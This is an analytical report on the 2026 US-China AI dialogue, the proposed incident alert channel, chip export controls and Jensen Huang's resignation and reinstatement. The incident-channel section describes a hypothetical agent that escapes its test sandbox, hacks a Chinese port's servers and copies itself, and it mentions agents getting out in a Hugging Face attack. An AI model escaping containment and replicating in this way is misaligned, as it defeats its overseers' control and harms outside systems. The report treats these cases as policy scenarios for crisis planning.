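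The greater risk may be that Washington loosens the controls to protect relations with China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". The Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to its main restricted list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. It had reportedly held back more than a hundred candidates, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. If officials also loosened or withheld controls to protect safety talks, Nvidia could gain from the talks even if they did not improve safety.

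Chip sales could, however, help inspectors verify any later agreement between the two countries to limit training. Data centres full of Nvidia chips, whose design an American company knows, would be easier to check than ones full of Huawei's. Nvidia could also design its chips to report their location and roughly what they are doing. But the chips could then report to American intelligence as well as to inspectors, and Beijing is restricting Nvidia's chips because it fears that kind of exposure.

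## The US-China AI dialogue agreed in September 2026

When Huang said in London that the United States should talk more with China, the two governments had already agreed twice that year to talk about AI. Trump and Xi first agreed in Beijing in May, and in September they added a channel for incidents and set a date for the next meeting. Neither government had published an agenda, so the content of the talks was still open to proposals.

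### Earlier talks, 2023 to May 2026

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says AI first became a topic for the two countries' leaders when Joe Biden met Xi in 2023. Officials held a dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls the delegations mismatched, because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and says the conversation drifted into politics and trade. In November 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues call this an agreement, but MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side's policy depended on the other's and that the governments had negotiated only the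 timing and setting of the announcement.

Interest revived in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Shortly before the Beijing summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that Chinese models would probably soon have similar hacking abilities, and that people could misuse a model from either country to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. After the summit, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, described the subject more broadly, citing the need to promote AI development and improve its governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

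Bessent expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks. In late July, ten weeks after the summit, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) still described the dialogue as upcoming.

### What the two governments agreed

On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent*. Bessent wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has a single sentence on AI and does not mention the proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*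 that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

Beijing accepted within the week. The White House published a fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical. Each establishes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House promises the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026". The word "next" suggests both governments counted the New York talks as the first exchange.

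The two governments' accounts use different names for AI. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text says "AI" throughout. The American name can mislead readers who know the field, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. The dialogue covers AI in general, including the models people already use.

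Neither text defines an incident, requires anyone to report one or sets a deadline for doing so. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear what would be serious enough to raise through the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That seems to rule out a joint regulator, but officials could still compare ways of testing models.

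ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports no major breakthroughs at the summit. It says the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw these arrangements as an effort to make stable relations depend less on the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

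The US and China took less than a week to agree to set up a direct alert channel for superintelligence incidents. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the governments were still developing it. They also planned to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models.

### How an incident channel works

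The two governments have not explained how their channel will work, but Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, outlined one after the May summit in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Their proposed channel would carry only technical facts. Using it would be voluntary, and neither side would use it to assign blame.

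Karson and Koh suggest that civilian agencies host the channel. The State Department could run the US side with technical help from CAISI, the government centre that tests frontier models. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI.

These offices would respond to incidents like this hypothetical one. An American laboratory is testing an agent's hacking skills one weekend when the agent finds a hole in its sandbox, reaches the internet and breaks into servers at a Chinese port, where it starts running copies of itself.

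1. The laboratory notices strange traffic, disconnects the agent and saves the records of what it did.
2. The laboratory reports the escape to CAISI.
3. American officials decide whether the event is serious enough for the channel and how much they can reveal. They then send the Chinese foreign ministry a short notice. It gives the time of the attack, the network addresses it came from, the software flaw the agent used, the steps the laboratory has taken, and someone to call.
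4. The foreign ministry passes the notice to specialists at the Cyberspace Administration, who alert the port.
5. The port's engineers block the addresses, repair the flaw and search for copies of the agent.
6. Chinese officials confirm that they have the notice and report what the engineers found. If a copy is still running on a server the laboratory did not know about, the Americans need to hear of it quickly.

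At no point does the laboratory hand over its model. The Chinese side can check some of what it has learned, but not all of it:

| Claim in the American notice | Can the Chinese side check it? |
|---|---|
| The attack came from these addresses at these times | Yes, in the port's own records |
| The agent used this software flaw | Yes, by testing the software |
| The laboratory has disconnected the agent | Partly, because the traffic should stop, but a copy may be waiting |
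| No copies are running in other countries | No |
| The attack was an accident during a test | No |

The last claim matters most, because an accident and an attack by an intelligence service may look the same to the port's operators. The notice is still some evidence of an accident, since a deliberate attacker has less reason to send one. Suppose Chinese officials initially put the chance of an accident at 10%. If they think Washington would send a notice after 80% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, as a cover story, the notice raises their estimate to 47%. If they think Washington would send one after half of its attacks, their estimate rises only to 15%. A notice that arrives before the operators have detected anything should count for more, because an attacker would want to keep the attack secret.

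If the port spots the intruder first, Chinese officials also need to be able to use the channel to ask someone in Washington whether an American laboratory has lost control of an agent. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a scenario in which China learns that an AI system in a third country is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The American and Chinese governments may have only minutes to act together.

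### Where the channel can fail

The laboratory may not notice the escape, or may hope to deal with it quietly. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes laws meant to prevent concealment. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control and the theft of a model's weights, and New York gives them about 72 hours to report. China also requires rapid reports of serious incidents. But an agent that needs minutes to break into a server can do a great deal in 72 hours. Karson and Koh concede that reporting systems in both countries are underdeveloped, but they would start on the channel anyway because the risks are growing quickly.

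American officials may then hesitate. A notice could embarrass an American company and expose it to lawsuits. If the agent used a flaw that nobody else knew about, the port needs to know what it is, but Chinese intelligence could also use that information to break into every other computer that runs the software. Officials might send the addresses at once and withhold details of the flaw until the software's maintainers had a patch, which would leave the port partly exposed.

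A crisis line also requires someone in Beijing to answer. According to War on the Rocks, a publication on security policy, the first US-China line was a telephone link between the presidents that dates from 1998, and a second, between the defence ministries, was agreed in 2008. Karson and Koh write that calls on the presidential line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese and an American aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence line requires 48 hours' notice to arrange a call, and China left it unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022.

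In each case the two countries were already angry with each other, as they might well be after an American agent shut down a Chinese port. This is one reason Karson and Koh want civilian hosts and frequent, routine use, so that the people at each end know one another before a crisis. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend standing meetings informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two countries' armed forces signed in 1998. They argue that such arrangements last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them.

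The definition of an incident may cause problems too. Karson and Koh exclude clearly hostile acts by a government, but the port's engineers cannot tell in the first hour whether they face one. The definition may also exclude the most instructive accidents. The attack on Hugging Face in July did little damage, so it might not have required a "large-scale response", but Chinese laboratories could have learned a lot from how OpenAI's agents got out.

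Accidents of that size would fit better into the dialogue, where there is time to discuss causes. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a US government workshop, similarly distinguishes formal reports of particular incidents from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge.

### What the dialogue could contain

MacCarthy and Schonander want this continuous exchange and little else. They propose regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies, who would start with three risks:

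- AI that helps people attack computer systems
- AI that helps people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
- unreliable AI, such as a model that writes faulty code for a power grid

The experts would compare how they test for these risks before a model's release and how they reduce them. Each side would adopt the safeguards it found useful, without asking for anything in return.

MacCarthy and Schonander advise against more ambitious agendas, at least for now. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the governments define red lines on matters such as cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might come later, once the exchange has built some trust.

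Their modest list also poses a problem, because tests for hacking and weapons skills are among the riskiest things to share. Bucknall and colleagues examined whether each of four areas of technical cooperation could speed up AI development everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or give a partner an opportunity for sabotage. They found that researching verification and writing common protocols were less risky than working on evaluations or shared infrastructure.

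Protocols are written definitions and procedures, such as what counts as an AI incident and who should report it to whom. They are fairly safe because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification might mean confirming how much compute was used to train a model, which does not reveal how to build a better one. However, inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security, and a partner who helped design the checks could build in a secret way to cheat.

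Evaluations carry more risk because a good test draws out the most a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A partner who shares such a technique for testing also shares a way to make models more capable. Even a plain score can help someone trying to build a dangerous model, since they can use it to tell whether their latest attempt was an improvement.

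Infrastructure is the most varied of the four. A shared computing cluster for safety research could also be used to train a harmful model, while software for running tests is much less sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues also see less danger in jointly checking the systems that monitor and control AI than in jointly testing the models themselves.

Bucknall and colleagues compared the areas but did not number them or try to rank them by usefulness. Any ranking by usefulness depends on what one hopes to prevent. The one below is based on what would do most to prevent a serious accident in the next year or two, and its ordering by risk follows their reasoning.

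| Area | Usefulness (1 = most useful) | Risk of leaking capabilities (1 = lowest) |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to contain and monitor agents | 1 | 3 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 2 | 5 |
| Incident definitions and reporting rules | 3 | 1 |
| Verification methods | 4 | 2 |
| A shared computing cluster | 5 | 4 |

Containment comes first because the worst accident of the summer began with agents leaving a test environment. Tests come second because a laboratory that underestimates a model will give it weak safeguards. Sheehan thinks the two countries could discuss such tests carefully, or discuss only general approaches if the details proved too sensitive. Verification would come first if the governments wanted a slowdown.

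### China's stated position on frontier risk

China brings considerable regulatory experience to such talks. It requires developers to register and test models, and Sheehan calls its AI rules the most extensive in the world. The early rules were mainly about controlling information online. Newer rules cover companion chatbots, the labelling of AI-generated content and, increasingly, agents.

In November 2026, MacCarthy saw signs that Beijing was ready to go further and address cyberattacks, biological weapons and the need to keep AI under human control. His main evidence is a report on frontier AI safety by a committee of the World Internet Conference, an international group affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration. He writes that the report uses "Western-style vocabulary and threat assessments". A common vocabulary would help an incident channel, because officials who describe a loss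 of control in the same terms would work out what has happened faster. The report has no legal force, and the committee does not speak for the Chinese government.

An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is more authoritative. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

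Xi said at the September summit that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Karson and Koh note that Xi has also singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern, and that China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

The emergency plan and the *Qiushi* essay are the hardest of these to dismiss as diplomacy, because both are addressed mainly to Chinese officials. They do not show how carefully Chinese laboratories test their models, and Kimi K3's weak safeguards against hacking are a reason for doubt. The two documents still give American negotiators something specific to ask about.

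### The case against talking

Semafor reported in May that American opinion on the talks did not divide neatly by party. Even supporters were wary of trusting China, and some sceptics thought a dialogue could backfire.

Part of the distrust is about verification. If a Chinese official says that a laboratory tests its models for dangerous abilities, the Americans cannot check. Sheehan accepts this but argues that the talks do not require trust. Over several meetings, experts can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, which helps them predict what the other side will do. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials similarly value the talks for the insight they give into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China would gain insight too. Sheehan's argument is enough to justify exchanging methods,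 but not relying on a promise to hold back a dangerous model, since an official may understand the danger and still break the promise.

Others fear that Beijing will use the talks to obtain concessions, above all on chips. Karson and Koh acknowledge that China has asked for something in return for joining earlier arrangements. They think China is less likely to do so if it feels as threatened by AI accidents as the United States does, because it would then want the channel for its own sake. Sheehan advises walking away if Chinese officials only want to bargain. The September agreement came without any concession on chips, but it also required very little of Beijing.

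MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure to restrict its open-weight models as an attempt to hold back its AI industry, so they would exclude that subject from the dialogue, along with chips. The dialogue could still cover ways to make open models more secure. But Washington could not use it to ask a Chinese laboratory to keep a dangerous model's weights private, which may be Washington's most important request.

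The third worry is that China will learn things that make its AI more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that safety technology is often dual use. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both safer and more useful. Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can yet measure safety that precisely, so experts would have to judge case by case.

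The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. Some AI safeguards can be shared in the same way. An engineer can explain how a sandbox blocks network access without describing the model inside. Training methods are much harder to separate from the model. According to RAND, a lack of earlier contact hindered similar sharing with China and Pakistan, which is a reason to start talking before an emergency.

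### Where Huang's proposal fits

From least to most ambitious, these proposals are an exchange of views, an incident channel, shared safety methods, agreed red lines, and limits on development that each country can check. The September agreement covers the first two. Huang's October proposal is closest to the third, as is MacCarthy and Schonander's plan. His preferred subjects, containment and monitoring, are a good choice for rivals because they are useful and reveal relatively little. He had gone further in April by proposing an agreement on what not to use AI for, which is a set of red lines.

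These writers mainly want governments to talk, while Huang wanted companies and researchers to talk to each other directly. In the example of the port, the laboratory's engineers know about the escape before any official does, and they understand it best, so direct contact between laboratories could save hours. The engineers could also reveal more than either government would like, so they would need rules on what they may share, and Huang did not suggest any.

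Huang also mixed safety with trade. Sheehan, McGuire, and MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep chip controls out of the safety talks. MacCarthy, like Huang, thinks the controls are a mistake, but he argues against them separately.

Huang was further from Beijing on existential risk than the American laboratories were. He dismissed existential fears a few weeks before the Communist Party's journal warned of a threat to human survival. Chinese officials who take that warning seriously would want to discuss loss of control, which Huang's agenda of sandboxes and monitors only partly covers.

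## Huang's resignation and the Shenzhen summit, November 2026

Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director. It named Colette Kress, the finance chief, as interim chief executive and gave no reason for his departure. The board had accepted the resignation a day earlier, according to a regulatory filing described in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen a week after the announcement, with AI on the agenda. Huang was out of office for the summit but had all three posts back by 23 November.

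### Allegations and findings

Huang resigned after press reports of extramarital affairs, according to *Jensen Huang resigns from Nvidia after affair scandal* (Orton, 2026). The New York Times reported that US officials suspected one of the women of being a Chinese spy. She was a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips, so the story soon turned to export controls.

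On 8 November, after press reports that Huang had been the target of foreign spies, Nvidia's board opened an inquiry. It added that nothing so far pointed to a breach of national security or a leak of Nvidia's secrets. The same day, Huang told employees that he had been unfaithful to his wife and promised to cooperate. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) recounts that the board still supported him at that point. On 11 November, the Times reported a second affair, with an Nvidia executive, and the board accepted his resignation that day. Nvidia has not connected any of this to his departure, so outsiders can't tell whether the board was more worried about espionage or about conduct at work.

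Huang answered the allegations under oath on 3 December. In the written version, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he says he did not believe the woman was a spy or an intelligence asset and never gave her sensitive or confidential information. He also says the US government never gave him a defensive briefing about her. These briefings warn people that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them.

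No US agency has published a finding that she worked for Chinese intelligence or that anyone directed Huang's views on China. Nvidia's commercial interest in good relations with China could explain those views, and people with no stake in its sales had also argued for safety talks.

### The return to Nvidia

Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said in mid-November that the board "does not intend" to bring Huang back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). On 22 November Trump wrote that he hoped the board would reinstate Huang, and it voted to do so the next day. Trump welcomed the vote, adding that the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law and saw no security risk in the reinstatement (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Huang later told senators that Trump had phoned him twice while he was out of the job,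 and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Nvidia said that its board had relied on input from senior levels of the government in concluding that there was no national security risk. That input has some value because the government knows more about Chinese intelligence than a company does. But it came from an administration whose president had publicly asked for the result, and Nvidia did not describe the evidence behind it. A committee of independent directors is still investigating, so no completed inquiry has confirmed the suspicion or ruled it out.

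### The export control bills

Congress was already working on tighter chip controls when the scandal broke. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to put three measures into the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Proposals that might fail alone have a better chance of passing as part of that bill. The details below come from *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

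| Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, with 150 days for allies to align their own controls |

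Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of 4 December, the final text of the defence package was still to come, and none of the three measures was law.

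The scandal probably made the bills easier to pass. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, had lobbied to strip a similar measure out of the defence bill. A year later MacCarthy found the leaders of both parties in the House apparently in favour of the new bills. But the measures already had serious support in July, before the reports about Huang's private life appeared.

The Blackwell ban would change little at first, because Washington already refuses to license those chips for China. It would mostly take the decision away from the administration, which can now relax the policy whenever it likes, as it did with the H200. If the ban became law in December 2026, it would last until at least June 2028.

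Beijing might want Blackwell chips in return for a promise on safety, and a ban would make that trade much harder. People who want to keep chips out of safety talks should welcome this, but anyone hoping for a stricter agreement that limits AI development might regret losing something the US could offer.

The MATCH Act could matter more to China in the long run. Beijing is willing to accept worse chips while its own industry improves, but that industry depends on foreign machines that need maintenance. An earlier version of the bill would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead.

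### The rule on rented chips

The Commerce Department moved faster than Congress, releasing a rule on remote access on 15 November. Remote access had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. It also applies to customers whose ultimate parent company is Chinese. For example, if a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary rents ten thousand accelerators in Malaysia, the rule covers the data centre because the subsidiary's parent is Chinese.

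The department also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would divert them. Companies with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption. The licence requirements would catch some smuggling as well as renting, since an exporter has to explain a shipment before it leaves.

Morrison Foerster says the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. But Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a delay of 90 days, which would put the start in mid-February 2027. Both may be right if the data-centre requirement starts later than the rest of the rule.

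Chinese companies could now face pressure from both governments. Beijing had required them to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, and Washington was restricting what they could use there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the bureau is part of the Commerce Department. MacCarthy mentions reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reservations. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, had negotiated the AI dialogue with He Lifeng in September. The Treasury was therefore arranging talks with China on AI safety while helping to write a rule to keep chips from Chinese companies.

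### The Senate hearing on 3 December

Scott invited Huang in mid-November to testify in December. Testifying was voluntary, but Scott said the committee could issue a subpoena if Huang declined, according to EconoTimes. Huang appeared on 3 December, two days after House lawmakers questioned him behind closed doors for more than eleven hours.

Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that", not Huang's affairs, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that some lawmakers accused Huang of lying about chip sales in China.

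Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had followed the rules. In his written statement, he said only that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a buyer it expected to pass them on to China or thought was already doing so. That could be true even if several customers did divert them. The statement does not address whether Nvidia should have known, which investigators will have to determine in the case of Megaspeed.

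Nvidia has meanwhile created a board committee for national security and export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer. According to Faisal, the company said on 30 November that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install Fleet Intelligence, software that can track processors for US government audits.

In his statement, Huang does not repeat his call for cooperation with China. He writes that America "must win the global AI competition" and should get the most advanced chips first. He mentions safety once, as something open models help researchers study. He also writes that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough. The hearing was about export controls, so the omission doesn't prove that he has changed his mind. He told Patel much the same about American leadership in April, but in that conversation he also argued for dialogue.

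The inquiry will continue. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, wants subpoenas for Nvidia's directors. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Secretary Lutnick, to use if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Two predictions

Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote on the day of the resignation that the scandal had come just before the planned AI safety talks, "extinguishing already faint hopes for cooperation on that front". The next day, MacCarthy quoted the column as the conventional wisdom and disagreed with it.

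Thorbecke's reasoning is that talks between rivals need some political cover at home, and a story about a suspected Chinese spy close to the head of Nvidia removes it. An American official who shares a testing method with China that month risks looking naive or worse.

MacCarthy expected the scandal to raise tensions and thought it would almost certainly lead to tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It might also revive the proposal to ban Chinese AI models, which had lost one of its best-known opponents. But he thought it was unlikely to stop the safety dialogue, because the two governments had already scheduled technical discussions ahead of the Shenzhen meeting and China seemed newly willing to discuss the most serious risks. MacCarthy had a stake in the dialogue, having co-written a proposal for one that summer.

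The two made slightly different predictions, so if talks survived but produced no cooperation, each could claim to have been right. A fair test has to cover both whether the leaders still discussed AI and whether they agreed on anything they would not have agreed on in September.

### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, their third summit of the year, and AI was on the agenda. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails".

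A guardrail could be a safety test before release, a ban on certain uses, or a promise to warn the other side about accidents. A promise to warn would place little burden on either government, but a ban would be hard to check, and a compulsory test would affect every frontier laboratory in both countries. The phrase does not commit either government to anything until they choose among these options.

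Trump also said that the two leaders had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what it meant. The omission matters because the White House also uses the term for ordinary AI. Depending on the meaning, guardrails could apply to products already on sale or only to superintelligence in the researchers' sense, which does not exist yet.

According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi had used similar words in Washington on 24 September. That was more than six weeks before the scandal, so this part of the Shenzhen outcome was not new. Beijing did not withdraw or cool its language after the scandal, which counts against Thorbecke's prediction.

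Bessent reported the most specific result on 20 November, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

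"Involved" could describe a commander who approves each strike, one who watches a system that fires unless told to stop, or one who only set its rules the day before. Even approval can be a formality if software proposes 200 targets an hour to one officer, who then has 18 seconds for each. An outside observer would also struggle to tell which arrangement is in use, because the same drone can work in any of them.

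Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 statements by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, because armies use AI in many other decisions. But only an American official had reported Bessent's version, whereas both governments endorsed the 2024 statements. China has never published the promise, so a Chinese general could not be accused of breaking it.

MacCarthy's prediction was more accurate. The leaders discussed AI and described their aims in compatible terms, and the controls tightened, as he had predicted. His prediction was also easier to get right, since it required only that the talks continue.

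Thorbecke can still point out that the summit produced little, but blaming the scandal requires showing that more would have been likely without it. The September agreement was nearly as limited, and a week before the summit the governments were still developing the incident channel. Progress was slow both before and after Huang resigned.

### How far the talks depended on Huang

The official talks do not seem to have depended on Huang. Bessent, Greer and He had prepared them, and the presidents met while Huang was out of office. The leaders also had reasons to meet that were unrelated to Nvidia. They agreed in Shenzhen to keep the trade truce due to expire in January, and they discussed tariff cuts on roughly $60 billion of trade, according to BigGo Finance.

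The chip rule tested the talks more than the scandal did. Washington released it four days before the summit, and it hurt Chinese companies directly, but Xi still met Trump. Beijing evidently did not make the AI talks conditional on access to chips, at least while the talks required so little of China.

Eleven days is a short absence, and officials plan a summit long in advance. Huang may have helped earlier by telling Trump that China was a competitor the United States could talk to. The two phone calls suggest that Trump listened to him. But the known results of Huang's lobbying concern chip sales, and nobody has shown that he influenced the AI dialogue.

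The scandal is more likely to have damaged direct contact between companies and researchers, the kind of cooperation Huang had proposed. Governments have diplomats and security officers to manage meetings with a rival. An American engineer who wants to compare sandboxes with a counterpart in Beijing now has to consider how a congressional committee would view the meeting, and the employer's lawyers may prefer that it not happen. Nvidia's new board committee on national security would probably take an interest in such contacts.
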